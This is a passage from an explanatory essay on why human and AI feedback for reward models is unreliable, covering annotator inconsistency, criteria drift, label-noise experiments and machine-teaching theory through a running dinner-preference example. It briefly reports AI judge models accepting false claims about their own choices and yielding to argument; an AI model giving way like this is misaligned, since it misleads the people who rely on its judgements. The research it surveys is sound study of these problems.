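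Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated majority votes among five annotators, filtering people by consistency flipped the harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

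According to the appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators would change about 11% of labels. Removing them also might not improve the labels, because an annotator who gives 95 to every prompt that mentions self-harm will get a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a request for prevention advice from a request for instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

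Repeating questions also won't catch a person who consistently misreads the criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If the assistant asks Ruth to rate menus for how healthy they are, and she thinks this means low in fat, she can give every menu the same score next month and pass the test. To catch this, the developer would have to interview her or compare how different groups use the word.

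### Criteria that change while people grade

Even people who understand a criterion may revise it once they start applying it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants tried EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs. They gave a thumbs up or down to lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets, while the tool searched for checks that would match their grades.

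Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hashtag and sometimes kept it, and started to wonder whether "Nike" was an acceptable entry when the tweet said "#Nike". The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

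Shankar and colleagues describe "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out what those criteria are by grading. Some participants went back and changed their earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, in order to match previous grades. Those grades would have improved that person's score on a consistency check.

Suppose Ruth is grading 50 menus and realizes only at the thirtieth that she doesn't want fish two days running. Her first 29 grades reflect a different standard from the rest, and a learner that assumes a fixed R will blend the two, as it did when she went from stew to pizza. She could regrade the early menus, but that only works if her standard doesn't change again.

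Shankar and colleagues doubt that people ever finish settling their criteria. They argue that the criteria depended on which outputs the participants saw, and compare this with the way courts keep interpreting the law as new cases arrive. They may be right, but they did not follow anyone long enough to find out. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also describes people refining and adding criteria after seeing outputs, and asks whether this is genuine drift or a response to the peculiarities of those outputs. Ruth's rule about fish would be just as useful for next month's menus. The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule, however, may have lowered their expectations, and might have kept the strict rule if the model had been better. Some designers already assume that people discover their criteria by working with outputs, as with the scoring tool presented in *Who's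 Keeping Score?* (2026).

### Explaining an answer they rejected

Asking annotators for their reasons might help if those reasons are still forming. Wu tested how far such reasons can be trusted by adapting the choice-blindness experiment to AI feedback. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. After some choices, a new page showed them the response they had selected and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

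In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response explaining that the planet Venus looks like a bright star in the morning. The page then displayed the response the participant had rejected, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

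This does not show that the original choice was wrong, and when a company collects feedback, it records that choice without swapping the responses. As with the faces, the participant may have had a real preference and then forgotten which option it was for, especially with only one response on the screen. Wu's analysis of the justifications gives this some support. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though they were looking at the other response. In 42 cases (21%) the reasons fitted the swapped response, and in 71 (35.5%) they were too vague to tell. Wu relied mainly on AI models to sort the justifications, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but many people seem to have remembered something of their first judgement without noticing the swap.

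The experiment is better evidence against using written reasons to verify labels. An annotator can write a fluent justification for either response, and Wu found that justifications for undetected swaps were no different from ordinary ones in length or writing time.

Another of Wu's results bears more directly on the labels. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic that already had a label for each pair. Wu's participants agreed with those labels 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But the existing labels came from other people, so the two groups might disagree while each is sure of its view. Showing the same participants the same pairs again, side by side, would help to settle this, and Wu lists it as future work.

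### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also investigated how much harm wrong labels would cause. Wu reversed the labels on a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with intact labels. The measures included pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred, and the reward margin, which is the average gap between the two scores.

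The margin shrank much faster than the accuracy. In the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. In the larger model, with 2 billion parameters, it halved when about 33% were wrong. Yet the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30% reversed. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking margin.

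This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Ruth chooses stew over pizza 73% of the time, so the fitted difference in reward is about 1.0. If someone reverses a random 20% of her answers, stew wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64% of the time, and the fitted difference falls to 0.57. With 30% reversed, it falls to 0.37. The fitted preference for stew weakens, but the assistant still ranks stew above pizza until half the answers are reversed.

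A smaller margin is not necessarily a problem, since halving every reward would leave the best dinner unchanged. Wu therefore tried best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models chose from up to 64 responses, and the model trained on the original labels scored their choices. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection helped. With half of them reversed, it was no better than picking at random, because such labels contain no information. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as N increased, so the selection would have seemed to be working to anyone who saw only those scores.

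The judge in this test had learned from HH-RLHF's existing labels, which Wu's participants often disagreed with. The test therefore measures how far the corrupted models departed from that judge, which may not closely reflect what people want.

It also matters which labels are wrong. In two further tests, Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the widest margins in one test and those with the narrowest in the other. Reversing the wide-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, whereas reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This is partly because, in Bradley-Terry training, each pair moves the model in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer labelled as worse. A correctly labelled pair that the model already separates by 3 points therefore counts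 for about 0.05, and one that it cannot separate counts for 0.5.

That can't be the whole explanation, because by the same rule a mislabelled clear case counts for about 0.95 in the wrong direction. Perhaps the lessons in the clear cases, such as staying on topic, recur so often that the model still learns them from the remaining pairs. The finer distinctions may appear only in the close calls.

Annotators are also most likely to be unsure of themselves on close calls, as the "slightly better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest. But Wu's test overstates the usual damage, because Wu reversed every close call, whereas an annotator who guesses gets about half right. Annotators would need a shared bias to do that much damage, such as preferring longer answers whenever they can't otherwise decide.

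### Attention, averages and AI judges

Boredom may be a simpler explanation for much of this inconsistency, but removing a few careless annotators would not fix it. Some annotators clearly do get bored, since an attentive reader is unlikely to give 91 out of 100 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, and that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predict who will be. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited only people with perfect approval ratings, and even the most consistent of them repeated just 81.5% of their labels. Everyone's attention may still lapse now and then, particularly on trivial tasks such as scoring a reply to "Hello".

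Statisticians might prefer to keep all the answers and use a richer model of the errors, perhaps with a separate reliability for each annotator and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could describe the inconsistencies, but argue that a non-attitude and a constructed preference need different treatment even if one formula fits both well. A richer model also needs repeated questions or further assumptions to tell firm disagreement from wavering, and most feedback datasets have almost no repeats.

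Averaging over many people works well if their errors are independent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), annotators compared AI responses that contained advertisements. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and found that the average preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. An average can evidently be stable even when individual answers are unreliable, but it would be just as stable if everyone made the same mistake.

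Both possibilities appear in the PluriHarms data. In each of two pairs of prompts, one about a reactor and the other about finding security flaws in an app, the prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Between a fifth and a quarter of people gave the two prompts in a pair scores more than 30 points apart. For the security prompts, these differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, and recruiting more annotators would only give a more precise estimate of that gap. Averaging over many people is also of limited use to Ruth's assistant, which is trying to find out what Ruth wants.

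Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of people. Wu tried the choice-swapping trick on fifteen of them, telling each that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine corrected almost every false statement, and the others went along with between 4% and 33% of them. The models did much worse when Wu correctly stated their choice but argued for the other response and asked them to reconsider. About half of the thirteen models with valid results gave in at least 91% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. Developers can also use a judge's first answer without challenging it.

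A consistent AI judge may still disagree with the people it replaces. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that AI judges can agree with one another while drifting from human judgement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge tried to predict which of two replies users had called much better. It was right only 60% of the time, even though it could see the users' personal details, and it favoured personalised replies far more often than the users did. A reward model trained on other users' choices reached 73%. When asked again about such pairs, the users themselves chose the same side only 74% of the time, so a perfect score was probably impossible.

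Someone also has to tell an AI judge what to look for. The nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study were doing this when their criteria began to drift.

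## What does optimal teaching guarantee, and what if the target is wrong?

Averaging over many annotators can cancel out individual mistakes. Machine teaching uses as few examples as possible, so it has no spare examples to offset a teacher's mistakes. Its guarantees assume that the teacher has the target right.

### Two examples are enough

Suppose Ruth's assistant has recipes for 100 dishes, numbered from mildest to hottest. Ruth enjoys everything up to dish 50 and nothing above it. The assistant knows that she has a cut-off but not where it is. She can teach it the exact cut-off by saying that dish 50 is fine and dish 51 is too hot, because only one cut-off fits both examples.

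The assistant here is a version-space learner, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and discards the rest. Ruth's two dishes form a teaching set, meaning that they leave only the right hypothesis. The size of the smallest such set is the teaching dimension, which is 2 for any cut-off inside the range. If the assistant saw her verdicts on random dishes instead, it would need both dish 50 and dish 51 to come up, which takes 150 draws on average. If it chose its own questions and halved the range each time, it would need up to seven questions.

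*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the same example on a continuous line from 0 to 1. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples or about 10 questions of its own, but a teacher still needs only two examples, however small the tolerance. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out that no finite set of examples can teach a version-space learner the exact threshold on a continuous line, because some space always remains between the closest examples on either side.

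A teacher who already knows the answer may still need examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones but can't transfer that boundary straight into a student's head, and so has to choose rocks to show. The teacher doesn't even need to be able to write the target down. Ruth doesn't need to know that her cut-off is "50", as long as she knows which dishes are on either side of it.

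The teacher does need to know how the assistant learns. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message, with the learner as the decoder. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the rule y = 2x with one example. The point (1, 2) is enough for a learner that uses ordinary least squares. But a learner that uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero, would underestimate the slope from that point. With a shrinkage setting of 0.5, the teacher has to exaggerate and show (1, 3) for the learner to infer a slope of 2. The same point would teach the least-squares learner a slope of 3.

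### When the cut-off is somewhere else

Now suppose Ruth believes she can handle anything up to dish 60, though her real limit is still 50. She tells the assistant that dish 60 is fine and dish 61 is too hot. Again only one cut-off fits, so the assistant is certain that her limit is 60, but it is wrong about dishes 51 to 60, a tenth of the total.

Those two examples could not have revealed the mistake. Any two neighbouring dishes labelled "fine" and "too hot" are a perfect lesson for some cut-off, so every mistaken belief about the cut-off produces a lesson as consistent as the correct one.

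More examples could have helped. Suppose Ruth also eats 20 dishes chosen at random (with repeats allowed) and the assistant records her reactions. Each dish has a 10% chance of falling between 51 and 60, where her reaction would contradict what she said about dish 60. The chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If one occurred, no cut-off would fit all the evidence, and the assistant would have a reason to question that evidence. But an efficient teacher who is sure of 60 would leave out those 20 dishes, because they add no information if she is right.

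The extra examples help only if they draw on something other than the mistaken belief. If Ruth labelled the 20 dishes from memory, by comparing each with her supposed limit, the labels would all agree with her first two answers. The MBA students who priced a keyboard after thinking about their social security numbers were consistent in much the same way. Two examples would have been safe if Ruth had eaten both dishes first. She would have found both too hot, and the assistant would have been left with 60 possible cut-offs, including the right one.

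A teacher who knows she is unsure can teach a range instead of a single target. If Ruth thinks her limit is between 40 and 60, she can say that dish 40 is fine and dish 61 is too hot, which leaves 21 possibilities. This is a poor lesson by the usual standard, which requires singling out a target, but it doesn't mislead the assistant, and it shows where a few more tastings would be useful.

### Teaching a reward function

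Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to demonstrations. They assume that the reward in each state s is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w·φ(s). A feature might be the colour of a square on a grid. If μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature when an agent follows policy π, then the policy is worth w·μ(π). The teacher, who knows the true weights w*, looks for the smallest set of demonstrations D that solves this problem:

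minimise |D|, subject to w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)) ≤ ε.

π* is the best policy under w*, and π̂ is the best policy under the weights the learner infers from D by IRL. The left-hand side of the constraint is the learner's loss, which is how much worse its behaviour is than the teacher's, judged by the teacher's reward. Brown and Niekum don't require the learner to find w* itself, since infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal behaviour.

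If the teacher takes action a in state s, the learner infers that a is at least as good as every alternative b:

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s,a) is the feature total from taking a and then behaving optimally. Each of these inequalities cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities for a policy are its behavioural equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal.

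Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top-left cell ends the task, the top-middle cell is grey, and the others are white. The optimal policy from the top-right corner goes down, along the bottom row and up to the end, avoiding the grey cell. Let w0 be the reward for a white cell and w1 the reward for the grey one, with a discount factor of 0.9. The long way round beats the direct route if

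w0(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≥ w0 + 0.9·w1 + 0.9²·w0,

which simplifies to 2.539·w0 ≥ w1. The only other constraint that matters is w0 ≤ 0, because otherwise the agent would do better to wander about collecting reward. So if a white cell costs 1, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539.

One demonstration from the top-right corner teaches both constraints. A demonstration from the bottom-middle cell teaches much less, because the routes through the grey and white cells are equally long. Avoiding grey there shows only that grey is no better than white, and the two could be equally bad.

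Brown and Niekum prove that any weights in the equivalence class give zero loss, unless they assign the same reward to every state. If the grey cell's true penalty is 10 and the learner infers 3, the learner will still take the same route. The teacher therefore only has to convey the boundaries of the class. This is a set cover problem, which means finding the fewest groups that together include every item on a list. Here the items are the half-spaces that define the class, and the groups are demonstrations.

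Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, first works out the optimal policy and its half-spaces and removes any that the others make redundant. It then generates candidate demonstrations from each starting state and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most uncovered half-spaces. They state that this is within a factor of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible if the demonstrations contain no errors. That is the standard factor for how much a fixed number of greedy choices will cover. The standard guarantee for the number of choices needed to cover everything is looser and gets slowly worse as the number of half-spaces grows.

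An earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining weights. On 20 random 9-by-9 grids, it stopped after five to eight state-action pairs, and the learner then chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. Set cover used 17 pairs on average and left the learner wrong in 0.7% of states. One reason for the difference is that demonstrating two equally good actions in the same state confines the weights to a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the earlier method measures the uncertainty as zero and stops. In one example, it stopped before providing any evidence about whether red cells were better or worse than grey ones. This false certainty arose even though the teacher's target was correct.

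Teaching by demonstration tolerates a teacher's mistakes better than the chilli example suggests. A teacher who thinks the penalty for the grey cell is 5 when it is 10 will still give the right demonstration, because the best route is the same. But if she thinks the penalty is 3 when it is 2, she will demonstrate the long way round even though the direct route is better. The learner will then rule out the true reward and lose 0.49 each time it starts from the top-right corner. The zero-loss result still holds, but only for loss measured by the reward she believed in.

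*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also assumes "an expert teacher who knows w*". It extends set-cover teaching to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and to several environments at once, but leaves noisy human feedback for future work. In its example with five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, because one demonstrated action counts as better than every alternative in that state. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can also rank two bad options. When the teacher is wrong, one mistaken action in a demonstration can impose several false constraints.

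### Which kinds of ignorance can a teacher afford?

In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) ask when optimal teaching still works if the teacher makes mistakes. Their learner sorts items into two classes. It starts with a score Q0(h) for each hypothesis h and multiplies that score by 1 − η whenever h misclassifies an example, where the learning rate η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 a single error eliminates a hypothesis, as in the chilli example, while at η = 0.5 it halves the score. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score.

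The teacher wants the learner's expected error to be at most ε. Devidze and colleagues use two measures of success for a teacher with imperfect knowledge. One is that the learner's actual error is still of the order of ε. The other is that the teaching set is no larger than a fully informed teacher would need for some error target of the order of ε. They consider four kinds of imperfect knowledge:

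| What the teacher gets wrong or lacks | Bound on the learner's error | Is the teacher's target correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's starting scores | ε(1 + δ2)/(1 − δ1) | Yes |
| The learning rate | None; it can reach about 1/2 | Yes |
| Labels for some of the examples | (ε·Qmax + δ2)/Q0(h*) | Not necessarily |
| The features the learner uses | (ε·Qmax + δ2)/(Q0(h*)·(1 − η)^(λδ1)) | Not necessarily |

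A teacher can be quite wrong about what the learner believes at the start and still do well. δ1 and δ2 are the largest proportions by which the teacher's estimates of the starting scores can fall below or rise above the true values. If ε is 0.001 and every estimate is within 20%, the learner's error is at most 0.0015. If the estimates are within 80%, it is at most 0.009. The teaching set is no larger than a fully informed teacher would need to reduce the error to 0.00067 in the 20% case, or 0.00011 in the 80% case.

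An error about the learning rate matters much more than one about the learner's starting odds, because it compounds with every example instead of entering the calculation once. The proof uses a learner with only two hypotheses, one always right and one always wrong. Suppose the learner starts by favouring the wrong one by 1,049 to 1. The teacher thinks each example cuts the wrong hypothesis's score to a quarter, and calculates that ten examples will bring the odds down to 1 in 1,000. But each example only halves the score, so after ten examples the odds are still 1.02 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and the learner is wrong 51% of the time. If the teacher makes the opposite mistake, she will give 20 examples when ten would do.

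Devidze and colleagues found that the main problem was stopping at the wrong time, and they suggest that the teacher check the learner's actual progress instead of predicting it. This is sensible advice for a teacher who has the right target, but checking progress doesn't reveal a wrong one. If Ruth quizzes her assistant about dish 55, she will mark the wrong answer, "fine", as correct and conclude that the assistant has learned her lesson perfectly.

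In the third case, the teacher has correct labels for only a sample of the items, and adopts the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on that sample. Here δ2 is the largest gap between any hypothesis's error on the sample and its true error, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ1. Qmax is the largest starting score, and h* is the true hypothesis. If the learner starts with equal scores for 67 hypotheses, as in the paper's experiment, the bound becomes ε + 67·δ2. A sampling gap of one percentage point would then allow an error of 67%. Devidze and colleagues count this as success because they treat δ2 as a constant, but making ε smaller does not reduce the 67·δ2 term.

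Noisy features are harder still, because the teacher may be wrong about what each hypothesis predicts for an item. λδ1 limits how many predictions can change. At η = 0.5, one changed prediction doubles the bound and three multiply it by eight. These two results also need assumptions about the data. In one illustration, two examples from the far edge of the data can teach the boundary, but a teacher without labels for them needs six.

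The experiment was more encouraging than the bounds. It used 160 images of moths and butterflies, with η = 0.5 and ε = 0.001. Teaching still worked when the teacher misjudged the starting scores by up to 80%, when she had labels for only half the images, and when the researchers added noise to the features. It failed, as predicted, when she misjudged the learning rate.

None of this covers Ruth's mistake about chilli. In this paper the teacher's target goes wrong only through missing labels or noisy features, and the labels she does have are correct. An entomologist can settle whether a picture shows a moth, so a teacher with enough labels and good features will end up with roughly the right target. The paper has no result for a teacher who sincerely holds the wrong target and labels examples to match. If her target is wrong on 10% of items and the learner differs from her target on at most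 0.1%, the learner's true error is between 9.9% and 10.1%, and more careful teaching only brings it closer to 10%.

Even a teacher with the right target can do harm by demonstrating the best behaviour, if the learner can't see what makes it good. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and alternate between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 per step. Going left and alternating between the first two cells looks the same to this learner, but averages −0.75. It is safer to demonstrate alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. That averages only 0.25, but the worst policy the learner could confuse it with averages −0.25.

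Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the largest value of w*·v over all directions v, of length at most 1, that the learner cannot see. When the true weights also have length 1, the risk runs from 0, where the learner can see everything relevant to the reward, to 1, where it can see nothing relevant. In the five-cell example it is 1. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it can see, their true rewards differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature totals. Haug and colleagues propose giving the learner more features. If Ruth chooses tomatoes by smell and the assistant sees only prices, she should tell it about ripeness before she shows it any more tomatoes. She can only do so if she knows that she chooses by smell, and people's reports of how they choose are not always reliable.

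### Should the learner assume it is being taught?

So far the learner has treated each demonstration as ordinary good behaviour, but people behave differently when they know somebody is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to cross a grid to a goal. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions, and everyone was told which colours were safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it to a partner went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the people who were showing the task.

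A learner can try to learn more from such demonstrations by considering why the teacher chose them over others. Brown and Niekum built a learner that favours reward functions under which the demonstrations are informative as well as optimal. It learned faster than standard IRL in a simulated ball-sorting task. However, the set-cover algorithm supplied the demonstrations, so the teacher was as informative as the learner assumed.

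Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and is trying to infer whether it may also walk on grass. A "literal" person, who is just going somewhere, uses grass and pavement equally often if grass is allowed. A "pedagogic" person, who is trying to teach, always walks on the grass if it is allowed. The robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees somebody take the pavement. That probability falls to a third if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. So if a literal person who doesn't mind the grass happens to take the pavement, a robot that assumes they are teaching will wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden.

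Let H0 be the literal person, and R0 the robot that responds as well as possible to H0. Let H1 be a pedagogic person who does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, and R1 the robot that responds as well as possible to H1. If U is the payoff they share, Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The first inequality holds because R1 is the best response to H1, the second because H1 improves on H0 when paired with R0, and the third because R0 is the best response to H0. The mismatched pairs, H1 with R0 and H0 with R1, rank second and last, so taking a teacher literally never does worse than treating a literal person as a teacher, whatever the task.

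Milli and Dragan tested this with real people's behaviour, using the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. One reason is that not everyone asked to teach behaved like the model of a teacher, which fitted 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

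Giving the robot a model that predicted people better did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that better prediction can lead to worse inference. In terms of dinners, suppose Ruth wanted something light on three evenings and had salad twice and soup once. On six other evenings she wanted something filling, and had soup twice and stew four times. One model has the frequency of each dish in each mood exactly right. Another wrongly gives soup a two-thirds chance when she wants something filling. Both treat the two moods as equally common. When Ruth has soup, the accurate model gives the two moods equal chances, while the inaccurate one gives a two-thirds chance that she wanted something filling. The second figure is correct, because she wanted something filling on two of the three evenings she had soup. The inaccurate model does better only because its mistake about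 soup offsets its mistake about how often she wants a filling dinner. Correcting one mistake in a learner's model of its teacher can evidently make its inferences worse if another mistake remains.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive, and so gives the person more control over the outcome, whether or not its model is accurate. We can weigh the two positions using their block-building example, in which the robot starts with a 20% belief in one of two shapes. Suppose one person in five does want that shape. The literal robot always builds the more common shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is right every time if people are teaching. If they are just building, half of those who want the common shape will make the move that it takes as a signal for the other one, so it is right only 60% of the time. The pedagogic robot is therefore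 right more often on average if more than half of people are teaching. Even if fewer are, a designer might still prefer it so that people who want the less common shape can get it.

Today's language models seem to tend to read more into an instruction than it literally says. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three of them incomplete instructions from two speakers, one who expected listeners to fill the gaps from context and one, "Literal Lisa", who did not. Even when feedback suggested that the contextual reading was probably wrong, Claude kept to it in 92% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. Some people also keep to the contextual reading with a literal speaker but become less confident, while others start to vary their interpretations.

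All of these comparisons assume that the person knows what they want. Without that assumption, the second inequality in Milli and Dragan's ranking can fail, because deliberate teaching may be worse than ordinary behaviour. If Ruth eats her dinners and sends back whatever is too hot, a literal assistant will gradually settle on dish 50. If she deliberately teaches it, she tells it 60. A pedagogic assistant would also read meaning into what she leaves out. If she writes a week of sample menus with no Ethiopian food, it may conclude that she wants it to avoid Ethiopian food, when she has never tried any.

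## How fast can anyone learn from a teacher who is still finding out?

Ruth could try some Ethiopian food and tell the assistant what she thinks as she goes, learning and teaching at the same time. In *Teaching and learning in uncertainty*, Jog and Loh (2020) worked out how fast a student can learn from such a teacher, using a model simple enough to solve.

### One bit and two noisy links

In the model, the truth is a single bit, such as whether Ruth likes Ethiopian food, and both answers start out equally likely. At each step, the teacher makes an observation that is wrong with probability p, then sends the student one bit. The student receives the opposite bit with probability q and has no other source of information. Both p and q are below 1/2, and all errors are independent.

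Suppose Ruth does like Ethiopian food and eats it once a week. One meal in ten is badly cooked and gives her the wrong impression, so p = 0.1. After each meal she calls out "yes" or "no" from a noisy kitchen, and the assistant mishears her 30% of the time, so q = 0.3.

Jog and Loh measure the learning rate, which is the number r for which the student's chance of being wrong after n steps shrinks roughly like e^(−rn). For somebody who observes the truth directly with error p and goes with the majority of the observations, the rate is

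D(½‖p) = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This is the relative entropy between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability p. It measures how quickly the biased coin's chance of giving an even split falls as the number of tosses grows. Ruth's own rate is 0.511, so her chance of being wrong falls tenfold about every 4.5 meals. If she already knew the answer and only had to communicate it, the assistant's rate would be D(½‖0.3), or 0.087, and its chance of being wrong would fall tenfold every 26 messages. Whatever Ruth does, the assistant can't learn faster than the slower of these two rates, because everything it learns has to pass through both links.

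### Forwarding, waiting and guessing

Ruth could simply forward each week's impression. The assistant then gets the wrong answer whenever exactly one of the two links fails, which happens with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), or 34%. The rate is D(½‖0.34), or 0.054.

She could also wait until she has made up her mind, then repeat her conclusion. This fails if she reaches the wrong conclusion or if the assistant mishears it too often, and the best schedule makes the two failures about equally unlikely. Over 100 weeks, she would eat for 15 weeks before starting to teach and then repeat herself for 85. The rate is

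D(½‖p)·D(½‖q) / (D(½‖p) + D(½‖q)),

which comes to 0.074.

Or each week she could send her best guess so far, meaning the majority of all her impressions to date. Jog and Loh's formula for this strategy gives 0.087 if the assistant takes a majority vote over all her messages, so here it is as fast as possible. But the result is very different if Ruth is the noisy link, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1:

| What the teacher sends | What the student counts | Rate at p = 0.1, q = 0.3 | Rate at p = 0.3, q = 0.1 |
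|---|---|---|---|
| Each raw observation | All messages | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| One conclusion, after waiting | Messages after the wait | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Best guess so far | All messages | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| Best guess so far | Only the latest messages | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Ceiling for any strategy | | 0.087 | 0.087 |

These are long-run rates. In Jog and Loh's simulations of best-guess teaching with a majority vote, the rates were usually reasonably accurate after about 100 steps, which for Ruth would be two years of dinners.

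### Repeating an early mistake

A student can learn more slowly from a teacher's best guesses than from her raw impressions, because the teacher may keep repeating early mistakes. Suppose Ruth eats one meal a week for ten weeks, and the first, second and fourth are bad while the rest are good. If she forwards her impressions, the assistant hears three noes and seven yeses (assuming it hears perfectly) and gets the right answer. If she sends her best guess each week, the early bad meals keep her saying no through week six, when her impressions are tied and she sticks with her previous guess. The assistant hears six noes and four yeses and gets the wrong answer, even though Ruth has guessed right since week seven.

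Jog and Loh prove that the probability that the teacher's best guess is wrong at least a fraction δ of the time shrinks like e^(−nδD(½‖p)). A student who hears perfectly and counts every message can be misled if the guess is wrong half the time, so the student learns at half the teacher's rate. Forwarding the teacher's observations instead would give the full rate.

Mishearing hurts forwarding more than it hurts best guesses. When the teacher's observations are close to coin flips, forwarding preserves a fraction (1 − 2q)² of the teacher's rate, while best guesses still preserve about half. The two are equal at q = 0.146, which matches a threshold near 0.15 that Jog and Loh noticed in their plots. Best guesses beat forwarding at any higher q, however accurate the teacher is, but forwarding wins at a lower q if the teacher's observations are noisy enough.

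A student who knows that the teacher is still learning can learn faster by ignoring the early messages. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, counting only the last 16% of Ruth's guesses raises the rate from 0.043 to 0.080. With a student like this, forwarding gives a higher rate only when q is below about 0.05. A student who hears perfectly can learn as fast as the teacher by using only the final guess.

So the damage comes from treating successive guesses as independent when they rest on much of the same evidence. A Bradley-Terry fit does this if Ruth answers the same question every week based on everything she has eaten so far. The participant in Shankar and colleagues' study gave bad grades to match earlier ones, so those grades weren't independent either.

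### The fastest possible teaching

Jog and Loh conjectured that no strategy could reach the ceiling for any p and q between 0 and 1/2. Their own formula reaches it at p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, as the table shows, but that left open whether a teacher could always do so. Ling and Scarlett (2021), in *Optimal Rates of Teaching and Learning Under Uncertainty*, proved that she can. The best possible rate is

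R* = D(½‖max(p, q)),

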